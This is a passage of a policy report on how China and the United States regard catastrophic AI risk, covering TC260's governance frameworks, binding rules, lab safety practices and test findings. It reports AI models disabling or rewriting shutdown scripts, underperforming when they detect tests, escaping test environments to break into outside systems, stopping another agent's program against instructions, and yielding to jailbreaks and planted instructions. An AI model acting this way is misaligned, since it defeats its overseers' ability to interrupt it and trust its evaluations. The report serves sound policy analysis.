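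Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, saw version 2.0 as evidence of growing concern in China about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can download them and remove the model's safeguards. The committee proposed few countermeasures, though, perhaps because open models are one of China's main ways of winning users abroad.

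Version 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026. TC260 wrote it with research institutes, companies and bodies that belong to the regulator, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The strongest warning in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is in the preface, which says AI has already begun to show a "self-accelerating" trend, in which models optimise themselves and improve recursively. It says people should therefore be alert to "whether the speed and direction of technical evolution will outrun human foresight and control".

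The Chinese wording is firmer than some English accounts of it. According to a summary printed with *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026), Beijing warned that AI "may show" a self-accelerating trend, but TC260 wrote that the trend had already appeared. It left open only whether humans would lose control of it. The committee was describing a process whose speed Amodei wants to limit by law, though it proposed no limit itself.

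Both sides of the argument could quote one sentence in the first section. In it, TC260 makes "promoting the innovative development of AI" the "first priority", but also makes preventing and defusing safety risks "the starting point and the end goal", gives development and safety equal weight, and promises to study common international guidelines for "catastrophic risks".

These phrases cannot all be taken literally, because if two things have equal weight, neither can be the first priority. They are also old. Party leaders have called development their "first priority" since the early 2000s, and TC260 used the same wording about AI innovation in 2024. Someone who quotes only "first priority" to show that China ignores the danger, or only "the starting point and the end goal" to show that it is cautious, is treating a stock phrase as a decision.

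The committee wants regulators to be tolerant towards research and to let companies try new products in *sandboxes*, supervised trials in which mistakes have limited consequences. It also wants them to act promptly when something threatens the public, national security or "human survival and development". Companies can therefore proceed by default, and regulators intervene when a danger appears. This resembles what Gao Wen recommended in Hong Kong and has the same weakness, since regulators may intervene too late.

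The fifth principle, which the official English version calls "Ensuring trustworthy application and preventing loss of control", begins with an existing problem, AI agents whose behaviour gets out of control. It then repeats almost word for word what Xi had said in Shanghai two months earlier about laws, monitoring, early warning, emergency response and keeping AI under human control. The committee also promises to seek answers to four questions from Xi's speech, so the speech can affect what officials do even though it isn't binding.

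TC260's catalogue of risks is the best evidence that somebody in the Chinese system is paying attention to the research. The committee writes that a model pursuing a goal may break rules, take system permissions without authorisation, deceive its evaluators and hide its abilities. A boxed passage describes models that disabled shutdown scripts to finish a task, models that deliberately performed worse when they noticed a test, and models that escaped their test environment and broke into real outside systems to raise their scores. The committee attributes these cases to industry reports and names no companies, but the last closely matches the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. TC260 concludes that such behaviour threatens people's ability to interrupt AI systems and to trust safety tests.

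TC260's catalogue also includes risks unrelated to losing control of AI. One is that "certain countries" use export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software. TC260 faults closed models, the kind that leading American companies sell, because outsiders cannot easily audit their safety rules. But it also admits that users can remove the safeguards from open models, which many Chinese companies release, and that the developer cannot then repair every copy.

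The framework also gives companies separate guidelines for developing, deploying, operating and using AI. Regulators are to grade risks by where a system is used, how intelligent it is and how widely people use it, and then match the precautions to the grade. The intelligence criterion matters most for catastrophic risk because it lets officials treat a highly capable model as dangerous before it has many users. One appendix sets out the principles for grading, and the longest appendix, at nine pages, is a framework for managing the risks of agents.

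In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a Chinese law professor, said that version 3.0 of the framework "is not mandatory" but "serves as a benchmark". Regulators may follow it when they supervise products, and companies that adopt it may win customers' trust. It has more influence than an American think tank's list of good practices would have, because Chinese companies have to keep on good terms with the regulator that guided its drafting.

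### Which rules bind companies

China regulates AI companies by law, but its most binding rules barely address catastrophic risk. Ng's *AI Policy in China* describes the country's AI policy as layers ranging from binding regulations to voluntary standards. Concern about loss of control appears mostly in the less binding layers.

| Rule | Legal force | Does it reach catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|
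| Registration of algorithms and generative AI services | Binding | Barely |
| AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law | Law, but without detailed duties | Only in general terms |
| Regulation on AI companions | Binding | No |
| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | Official guidelines | Partly, through control of agents |
| Framework 3.0 | Voluntary | Yes, explicitly |

Chinese rules from 2022 on recommendation algorithms and from 2023 on generative AI require a company to register and assess its service if the service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. This test reflects the regulator's worry about influence on the public. A public chatbot easily meets it, but the ability to help someone design a virus does not by itself trigger registration. The 2023 rules also exempt AI that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public in China. If a Chinese laboratory's agents broke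 out during an internal test, as OpenAI's did, the registration system would probably not cover them.

A clause in the amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, supports AI research and calls for stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* finds that the clause creates no new binding duties. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* describes it as a legal basis for later rules. China's legislature included AI legislation in its 2025 and 2026 work plans but has published no draft of a comprehensive law. Scholars have written their own drafts, and one, led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, would require a licence for high-risk AI activities.

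The May 2026 guidelines on agents come closer to addressing catastrophic risk. The Straits Times reports that the regulator and other agencies told developers to improve their ability to discover, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. The guidelines name "operational loss of control" as a risk and call for users to keep the final say over an agent's decisions. These measures would help with an agent that deletes a company's files, and in the early stages of something worse, but they don't prevent a company from building a more capable agent than it can control.

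Beijing can move faster when it considers a harm urgent. One regulation bars companies from offering AI partners to children but still welcomes other companion services that meet defined requirements, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* by Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety group. In 2026 the government also introduced controls on exporting AI. Concordia AI judged in October that these would not end open models. When such controls were still a rumour, Arcesati could not tell whether they reflected fear of dangerous models or a wish to keep valuable technology in China.

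China lacks a binding rule on dangerous capabilities, but not because of secrecy or haste. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2026) noted in September that the regulator has flagged both loss of control and the misuse of AI in biology. The regulator can require tests before release, but has so far chosen to give advice instead. Lu calls China's requirements for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which companies build their products, "modest". Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expected Xi's speech to lead to more testing before release and stricter limits on what companies may publish.

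### Is this only talk?

A sceptic can fairly say that all this has required very little of China. *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (Axios, 2026) quotes an analyst who said that Beijing had used talks under President Biden mainly "to gather information about the United States" and had often sent diplomats without technical expertise. The analyst's proposed test for future talks is whether China sends technical experts. Even a government that mostly wanted to look responsible, and to attract the many countries without frontier AI, would have good reason to publish warnings about loss of control.

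Foreigners were certainly among the intended readers of Framework 3.0. Its official English version runs to about 80 pages, longer than the Chinese.

Some of the evidence is hard to explain as a performance for foreigners. Politburo sessions instruct Chinese officials. The State Security minister wrote for a domestic journal and put Party rule first, which someone trying to impress Western safety researchers would not do. TC260 described loss of control in 2024, two years before American executives recently called for a slowdown, and has revised the description as new incidents occurred. Warnings to subordinates also have a small downside for the government, because a regulator can later use them against a company that the government wants to succeed.

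The claim that China's leaders do not believe in catastrophic AI risk is false in its strong form, since Xi, the premier and the internet regulator have all treated loss of control as a possibility that the state should prepare for. A weaker version is easier to defend, because the leaders appear to believe in the danger but not to think it is as close as Amodei does. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report by a major state-affiliated think tank that accepts the risk of losing control of AGI but ranks it a medium-to-low priority because it is unlikely in the near term. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that, before Anthropic's Mythos appeared in April 2026, Chinese leaders had raised the subject but "haven't made up their mind".

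The claim that China gives catastrophic risk low priority has more support than the claim that it ignores the risk. The binding rules protect political stability first, the numerical targets are for adoption, and the measures against catastrophic risk are advisory. Lee thinks China's main debate is between control and speed, with the Ministry of State Security and the Cyberspace Administration on one side and the planning and industry ministries on the other. Officials who worry about frontier risk have much less authority than either group. Lee also finds little sign of restraint in the armed forces' published doctrine.

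This ranking differs from the one American speakers usually describe, which puts growth at the top. If leaders came to think that an uncontrolled AI could threaten the Party's hold on power, loss of control would be near the top under this ranking. Chen's article shows how that might happen. He already regards AI as a political danger, though for now he is concerned with the people who use it.

The documents do less to settle the claim that China would refuse to slow down. No Chinese official text in this record offers to limit how capable AI becomes, alone or with others, but none rules out a joint limit. Beijing supports an international institution, has asked for a stop button and says it will study common guidelines for catastrophic risks, all of which could be part of an agreement to slow down. The Foreign Ministry's hostile reply in September was to an American proposal that would have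 preserved the American lead. The documents fit both a government that refuses any slowdown and one that is waiting for better terms.

### Promises kept and broken

The claim about China's reliability concerns its conduct, so its record on agreements is relevant. China's only substantive bilateral commitment on military AI came in November 2024, when Xi and Biden agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks* reports that little more had followed. No one has publicly shown that either country broke the agreement, but a violation would be hard to detect from outside their nuclear commands.

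The same report quotes Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, who considers China's "willingness to make and abide by robust international commitments on AI safety" to be low. China's decision not to sign in Seoul gives some support to the claim that it is unwilling to make such commitments. Because China has made so few commitments on AI, evidence that it is unwilling to keep them has to come from other subjects.

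The most relevant case is the pledge on commercial hacking that Xi and President Obama made in September 2015. The American security company FireEye reported the following June that break-ins by Chinese groups had fallen sharply. But the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, so other causes must have contributed, possibly including Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces and American criminal charges against five Chinese officers.

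The improvement did not last. In November 2018 a senior official of the US National Security Agency said that China was violating the agreement. The next month the Justice Department charged two Chinese hackers with stealing from more than 45 technology companies and linked them to the Ministry of State Security. Beijing denied the accusation. The pledge included no inspections, and it banned hacking for commercial advantage but not ordinary espionage, though both may involve the same break-in. An AI agreement could have the same two weaknesses.

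On the day of the pledge, Xi also said that China did not intend to militarise the islands it was building in the South China Sea. By 2018 China had put what it called defensive missiles on some of them. Hong Kong is a more serious example because China had signed a treaty, promising Britain in 1984 that the territory would keep its freedoms for 50 years after the 1997 handover. Britain declared in 2021 that China was in continuing breach of the treaty. China says it has met its obligations and that Britain has no right to interfere.

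China has a better record on promises that did not affect its security or sovereignty. Under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, it agreed to stop making chemicals called CFCs by 2010. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one of them, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Using air measurements from South Korea and Japan, scientists traced about half of the increase to eastern China, where factories had apparently been using it illegally to make foam. The Chinese government cracked down, and by 2019 emissions had fallen again. The central government seems not to have ordered the cheating, but it did not stop it until outsiders published the evidence.

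China has mostly or entirely refrained from nuclear testing since 1996, although doing so is a sacrifice. It announced a moratorium that July and in September signed the treaty banning all nuclear tests, though neither China nor the United States has ratified it. Seismic stations around the world would detect any sizeable test and have found none by China since the moratorium. American officials have accused China of very small secret tests, which Beijing denies.

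These cases do not support the blanket claim that China breaks its agreements, but they also do not show that inspection alone would be enough. Satellites could detect the missiles arriving in the South China Sea, and China installed them anyway. China corrected its conduct over CFC-11 when others caught it, because cheap foam mattered less to it than avoiding embarrassment. If its leaders regard frontier AI as vital to national power, its conduct under an AI agreement will be more like its conduct in the South China Sea than over CFC-11. Inspections would still be valuable because America could learn of violations in time to respond.

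Cooperation between the US and China has been fragile when it depends on goodwill. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary. In July 2024, Beijing suspended talks on nuclear arms control to protest American weapons sales to Taiwan. The two governments' new channel for AI incidents could fail in the same way if an accident happened during an unrelated dispute, even if neither side broke a promise.

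## What Chinese laboratories, scientists and the public think and do

China's binding rules barely cover catastrophic risk, so a Chinese company that tests a model for dangerous abilities or holds one back usually does so by choice. Because the company gives something up to do this, the choice is evidence of concern.

### What the companies have promised

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu (now Z.ai), signed a set of safety commitments. China's AI Industry Alliance organised the commitments under a state-affiliated think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models for weaknesses by attacking them before release, protect their data and infrastructure, and be more open about what their models can and cannot do. China Media Project's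 *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) reports that Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw in the commitments "a surprising consensus" among leading developers in both countries.

The consensus dealt more with methods than with limits. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries had promised to define an intolerable level of risk, and not to develop or deploy any model they could not keep below it. The Chinese commitments set no such limit. China Media Project adds that the Party's political goals for AI constrain what individual companies and scientists can do, so a company may sincerely promise openness but not have the final say over what it discloses.

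Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the 16 that signed voluntary safety commitments in Seoul. The signatories promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025, and as of mid-2026 Zhipu had not done so. It was not the only signatory to fall short. Mistral, a French company, scored no better on safety frameworks in the index described below.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI in July 2025. It is the closest thing China has to an American company's safety framework. It covers seven dangers, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, self-replication, deception, and AI that does AI research without control. For each danger, it sets a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" for intolerable risk. A model below the yellow line can go into routine use. A model between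 the lines needs stronger safeguards and controlled release. If a model crosses the red line, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both.

The laboratory tested recent frontier models against these lines and found that none had crossed a red line. None had crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research either, but most had crossed it for persuasion, and the laboratory could not rule out that models had crossed it for biology and chemistry. Two Chinese organisations have written down the conditions under which a developer should stop, but no company has to follow their rule. Since no model has reached a red line, nobody knows whether even the laboratory would follow it.

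### What they publish

Outsiders cannot check whether Chinese developers tested most of their models for safety. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It could match a published safety result to a specific model in 31 cases, or 3.6%, and only nine of those results were available by launch day. It found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 models.

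The figure somewhat overstates the problem. Companies may have run tests without publishing the results. The count also gives a minor variant from 2021, when hardly anyone published such tests, the same weight as a 2026 flagship model. Google and Meta also release many small models, which a fair comparison would count in the same way.

When DeepSeek released its flagship model V3.2 in December 2025, it said the model came close to the best American ones. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no sign that the company had tested the model's safety before release.

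The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) allows a comparison between countries. The institute is an American nonprofit that organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, under 37 headings, and seven outside experts graded each company from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0). The experts included Zeng Yi, who runs a Beijing institute for AI safety.

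| Company | Country | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US/UK | 2.01 | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | F | D- | F |
| xAI | US | 0.65 | D- | D | F |
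| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | F |

None of the three Chinese companies had published a safety framework, and all three failed on risk assessment. The experts thought the companies' grades were due more to Chinese regulation than to the companies' own initiative, and described leaving the most serious dangers entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity".

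The index mostly rewards disclosure, so a company that tests carefully but discloses nothing scores badly. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey. Z.ai answered it.

Some Chinese laboratories have improved their practices since the index's evidence cutoff in June. Concordia AI reported in September that Z.ai released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, and in October that Moonshot, which the index does not grade, was curbing the use of its Kimi models for cyberattacks. The Future of Life Institute credited Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has a new top-level department for AI data and safety, but the work described in TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department*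 (2026) is mostly finding, generating and cleaning training data.

### Do American companies of similar size do better?

The three American leaders score much higher than any Chinese company, but they are also much richer. Among companies closer in size, the results are mixed. Alibaba and Meta are both huge internet companies that can afford extensive testing, but Meta scored about half a point higher and has published a framework. Among the start-ups, there is no American advantage. xAI scored lower than Z.ai despite raising far more money, and slightly higher than DeepSeek.

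The law accounts for some of the difference. California's SB 53 requires a safety framework only from frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so an American start-up the size of DeepSeek would not need one.

Size is a poor excuse, though. Scott Alexander estimates that a company could do its own testing for dangerous abilities for about $25 million a year. In October 2026, DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion with Tencent's backing (Peng, 2026, *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*). A year of tests would use about 0.2% of that. A framework is a document and would cost even less, so if DeepSeek had none by mid-2026, cost was not the reason.

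### What testers have found

DeepSeek recently paid Concordia AI to assess the risks of its V4 Pro model, with the fee agreed in advance. In November 2026 DeepSeek allowed publication of the resulting report, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which covers cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests through the model's public interface, and DeepSeek had no power to change or veto the findings.

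The model's dangerous abilities were below those of the best American and best open models in all five areas. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat the human baseline on some biology tests and showed only limited ability to copy or improve itself.

The DeepSeek model's safeguards were weaker than its modest abilities might suggest. When attackers adapted their prompts to get past its refusals, its safety scores fell by 40 to 65 points out of 100. Extra filters restored 18 to 47 of those points, but DeepSeek publishes the model's weights, so users can leave the filters out.

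Concordia AI also tested whether the model would let itself be shut down. It rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of the relevant cases without filters and in 12% with them. Fangcun AI, another Chinese group, found similar behavior in a different DeepSeek model, which it tested without funding or special access from the company. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), that model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent, but in 2% when the instructions told it to allow shutdown. In another test, it stopped a different agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere.

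Both groups warned that the models often seemed to know they were being tested, so the figures may not match behaviour in ordinary use. An American model has shown the same fault. In 2025 the American group Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its own shutdown in about 80% of runs when it had not been told to allow shutdown, and in 7% when it had.

The timing of Concordia AI's report weakens it as evidence of caution. If the digits in the model's name are a date, 13 August, as in DeepSeek's other version numbers, the results came out more than three months after the model. Results published that late can inform users and help improve the next model, but they cannot stop the release of the model tested.

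In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with American ones on 19 benchmarks. With a common trick for getting around refusals, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their work. The center ran the downloaded models itself, so the results exclude any filters DeepSeek uses on its own service. That is a fair test of an open model, since criminals would use it the same way. The test is more than a year old, however, and Concordia AI found that safety had improved substantially even between DeepSeek's April and August models.

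In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported that a joint investigation into Chinese models had found, among other things, that their behaviour and security may differ from those of American models in ways that ordinary tests miss. This could be true, since a developer could train a model to behave badly only in rare circumstances. But no Chinese company could dispel this suspicion by passing more tests, so it is a better reason to inspect how companies train their models than to conclude that they are careless.

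Chinese state bodies have criticised their own industry too. According to Concordia AI, CAICT found in 2025 that most of the coding models it tested lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. It has since invited companies to register for a new round of voluntary assessments, as ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reported.

### What Chinese scientists say

Several of China's most eminent computer scientists have repeatedly warned in public that AI could be catastrophic. In May 2023 Zeng Yi and Zhang Ya-Qin, a Tsinghua professor and former president of Baidu, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Two months later Zeng told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction in the near or long term.

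The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of private meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, have produced more specific proposals. Participants have included Zhang, Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award (the highest prize in computer science), and Xue Lan, the Tsinghua professor who moderated the Hong Kong session. At the first meeting, in England in October 2023, the participants urged leading developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. In Beijing in March 2024 they agreed on a list of red lines, including one that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Amodei asked for a legal limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement more than two years later.

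At the Shanghai meeting in July 2025, the scientists asked developers to show that their systems were safe before deploying them, and asked governments to agree on verifiable red lines. Zheng Nanning, the professor who lectured the Politburo on AI that April, was among the Chinese experts who spoke about loss of control around then, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. In October 2025 Yao and Zhang signed a call that goes further than anything Amodei or Altman has asked for. It would prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely, and strong public support.

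These statements refute the claim that nobody in China takes the danger seriously. Their weakness is that the best-known signatories are professors, who can advise the government but do not decide when companies such as DeepSeek train new models. American statements have less of this weakness, because the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

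Chinese research on AI safety has grown. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 papers a month on frontier safety over six months, and much of the work came from 11 research groups. Concordia AI, which publishes that series, counted about 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Chinese AI research in general has also been growing, so these counts don't prove that safety's share of it has increased. Most of the groups are at universities, and nobody has published good figures on their funding. In February 2025 several leading institutions founded the China AI Safety and Development Association, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described as China's self-declared counterpart to the British and American safety institutes.

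Other Chinese experts and executives are sceptical. In response to the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, said that not developing AI was the greatest insecurity. Robin Li, who heads Baidu, said in 2024 that AGI was more than ten years away and that he feared AI was improving too slowly. Gao Wen and Gong Ke, the speakers in Hong Kong, object to a general slowdown but do not deny that individual systems could be dangerous.

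Laboratory staff seldom speak publicly about these risks. Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, did so at a conference in Wuzhen in November 2025, saying he was positive about the technology but pessimistic about its effect on society. He expected AI to take over much human work within 10 to 20 years and thought companies had a duty to warn people. Chen was talking about jobs, as was Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek engineer whose blog post appeared a year later.

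### Fudan University on a conditional pause

In June 2026, Fudan University researchers gave the most detailed Chinese response to an American proposal. The proposal came from Anthropic, which had warned that AI might be designing its own successors within two years. Anthropic wanted the world to be able to slow or pause AI development, provided that well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopped together and could verify that the others had stopped.

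The researchers, led by Yao Xu, thought this could not work, for three practical reasons. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a company can train a model out of sight in a private data centre. Models change in weeks or months, so the technology would go through several generations during negotiations. Thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source groups are developing AI, and no pause could cover them all.

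Their first two objections have some force. The third is weaker, because a pause on frontier models would not need to cover thousands of developers. Few organisations have the chips to train such models. This may also make verification easier than the researchers suggest, since a data centre that draws as much power as a city is much harder to hide than an algorithm.

Much of the paper is about motive. It notes that Amodei had not signed the 2023 letter and that Anthropic released Fable 5 five days after proposing a pause. The company's refusal to allow mass surveillance covers only Americans. The paper also cites reports that Anthropic had sent six engineers to the National Security Agency, where they were helping it use the Mythos model and design offensive cyber operations. A Chinese official who read this would reasonably wonder whether the pause was meant to apply to the American government.

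The Fudan researchers agreed at the end of their paper that AI could advance faster than governments can respond, but they also wrote that no state is inclined to restrict its own capabilities voluntarily. This is the refusal claim applied to every country. Americans who say that China will not slow down and Chinese scholars who say that nobody will are making nearly the same argument, and each group can cite the other as proof.

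### Surveys

There is little good survey evidence about Chinese AI researchers. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 researchers who had published at two leading conferences when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median estimate for a 50% chance of this was 28 years among those who had been undergraduates in China and 76 years among those who had been undergraduates in America. But the survey is ten years old, it grouped people by where they had studied, and some of the Chinese graduates probably worked in America.

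Zeng Yi's group asked about a pause in April 2023, days after the open letter appeared. Of 566 participants across China, about 27% supported a six-month halt to work on systems more powerful than GPT-4, and more than 90% wanted every large model to be subject to a framework for ethics, safety and governance. Gao took a similar position three years later, strongly supporting rules but giving much less support to slowing down. The participants were volunteers, however, and people who answer a safety institute's questionnaire are probably more worried than most.

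The wider public seems optimistic. In the 2019 World Risk Poll, which Gallup carried out in 142 countries, 59% of respondents in China said AI would mostly help their country over the next 20 years, and 9% said it would mostly harm it. In North America, 47% said it would mostly harm their country. In a 2024 Ipsos poll, 83% of Chinese respondents agreed that products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos polled online, and it cautions that its Chinese respondents are more urban, better educated and richer than the population as a whole.

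Neither question mentions catastrophe. Someone can like a translation app and still fear AI escaping human control, so these polls show that people like AI products but provide very little evidence about the belief claim.

Censorship may also lead people to hide their views from pollsters. The political scientists Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick measured this with a *list experiment*. They gave half their respondents a list of harmless statements and asked how many they agreed with, but not which ones. The other half received the same list plus a sensitive statement about the Communist Party. The difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share who agree with the sensitive statement, without revealing any individual's answer. More than 90% of people supported the Party when asked directly, compared with between 50% and 70% in the list experiment.

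Survey respondents in China face much less danger in discussing AI than in discussing the Party. But the government wants everyone to adopt AI, and respondents might hesitate to criticise a national campaign. They may also overstate their worries about loss of control, since Xi himself warned about it in July 2026 and the worry is now part of the official line. Nobody has published a list experiment on AI in China, so the size of either distortion is unknown. Censorship also affects what people know, which no survey technique can correct.

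Chinese scientists' views on AI risk are hard to judge, mainly because many have not stated them publicly. Employers can see who signs an international statement, so a missing signature is weak evidence of disagreement. For the same reason, a signature is somewhat stronger evidence of agreement.

### Are Chinese organisations racing to superintelligence?

The answer to ChinaTalk's headline question, "Is China racing to AGI?", depends on who counts as China. The government's plans are mostly about applying AI. An essay in *Weekly*, an issue of a chip-industry newsletter, criticised Washington's old assumption that Beijing was "running the same race as the United States, just a few steps behind". The House Homeland Security Committee describes a different kind of contest, in which China spreads open models to make other countries depend on them.

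Publishing a model's weights gives the work to every rival, so it is an odd way to seek the decisive advantage that the dominance doctrine promises. The practice makes sense for a country that is behind and wants users. A government that thought it was about to win the race to superintelligence would probably stop it, so a sudden end to Chinese open models would be a warning sign. The export controls that China introduced in 2026 did not stop the release of open models.

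The companies are more ambitious. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's goal was AGI, and that the ban on advanced chips was a problem for it while money never had been. In September 2025 Eddie Wu presented Alibaba's roadmap to superintelligence, in which AI first learns from people, then assists them by acting on its own, and finally surpasses them by improving itself. The last stage is the recursive self-improvement that Amodei wants to limit. Academics have been ambitious too. In 2023 Zhu Songchun, who runs a Beijing institute devoted to general AI, proposed that China pursue it in the spirit of "two bombs, one satellite", its Cold War programme to build nuclear weapons and put a satellite in orbit.

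Chinese companies' spending has risen too. Alibaba's 2025 plan was to spend $53 billion over three years. By May 2026, journalists had reported that ByteDance was considering about $70 billion for that year alone. But the American figures are much larger. Amazon alone planned to invest about $200 billion in 2026, and the $12 billion that DeepSeek sought in October is less than a fifth of what Anthropic raised in a single round in May.

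A shortage of chips limits what Chinese laboratories can do, whatever their ambitions. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* says that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely mainly on Nvidia's chips, and that American controls make it costlier for China to manufacture its own at scale. CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues in *Securing the AGI Laurel* that national totals are the wrong measure, because China needs only enough chips in one place for one laboratory to match the Americans. When the largest American training cluster had about 100,000 chips, CSIS thought China could match it and perhaps keep up with clusters several times that size. But if the trend continued, a single frontier model would need millions of chips by 2030, and the shortage would then matter.

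By that argument, a Chinese state race would involve the government taking chips from several companies and giving them to one laboratory. It is not known to have done this. Chinese companies compete with one another for chips, staff and customers, much as American ones do. The government could be running such a project in secret, but diverting hundreds of thousands of scarce chips would leave the country's best-known companies visibly short.

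Some people argue that Chinese laboratories can only follow American ones. The House Homeland Security Committee found that much of their apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. If so, they will struggle to take the lead by copying, because a company cannot copy a model that does not exist yet. A close follower can still frighten a leader into hurrying, and *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems.

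Alibaba would want better AI to sell even if America had none, so its ambition alone doesn't show that it is racing. Rivalry probably speeds up its work, but there is less evidence for this on the Chinese side than on the American, where executives say openly that they cannot slow down because of China. Liu Shengyu's remark about joining a "cruel arms race" is one of the few comparable statements from inside a Chinese laboratory. Lian Jye Su, the Omdia analyst, told reporters that Beijing regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability", according to The News International. That would give the state a reason to keep developing AI whatever its rival does.

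### Belief, priority and behaviour

The American claim that China ignores AI risk is wrong about what China's leading scientists believe. It may be right about some company heads, but most of them have said too little about losing control of AI for outsiders to tell. Surveys don't settle what the public believes either, though the Chinese government evidently faces less popular pressure to restrain AI than the US government does.

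The claim is stronger when it concerns how much priority Chinese companies give to safety. Testing and disclosure cost little compared with what the companies raise and spend, so companies that don't do them are choosing not to. The Asia Society's observers found that Chinese laboratories treat safety as compliance, which suggests the simplest explanation: the companies do what the regulator requires, and it requires little. If so, the remedy is a Chinese rule, which Beijing could impose on all its companies at once.

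Chinese companies do much less to reduce AI risk than the three American leaders, and about as much as xAI and Mistral. Americans who cite Chinese carelessness are therefore describing something real, but much of it is typical of companies that are behind, including American ones.

Carelessness is also less dangerous at a lagging company because its models can do less harm, but that protection is temporary. Anthropic could limit who used Mythos Preview because it had not published the weights. A Chinese developer whose model is as good at hacking as Mythos Preview will have to decide whether to publish its weights, a step it could not reverse. Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 suggests that at least one company has begun to think about this decision.

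## What the American record shows

A Chinese official has many public sources for judging whether Washington takes catastrophic AI risk seriously, including presidential orders, companies' test results, and employees' public disagreements with their bosses. The official should ask the same questions that Americans should ask about Chinese documents: whether a text binds anyone, whether it covers catastrophe or some milder harm, and whether the speaker gave anything up.

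### Rules made and dropped, 2023 to 2025

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 two days before the Bletchley summit of November 2023. The order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require companies to tell the government when they trained very large models, how they protected the weights and the results of their safety tests. The threshold was 10^26 computing operations, about five times what outsiders estimated for GPT-4. The order's definition of a dangerous model included one that could help make biological weapons, carry out powerful cyberattacks or evade human control through deception.

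The American reporting requirement addressed loss of control more directly than any duty Beijing has imposed on companies. The requirement was light, though, because a company whose model failed every test had to report the failure but could still release the model. The Commerce Department proposed detailed reporting rules in September 2024 and never finished them.

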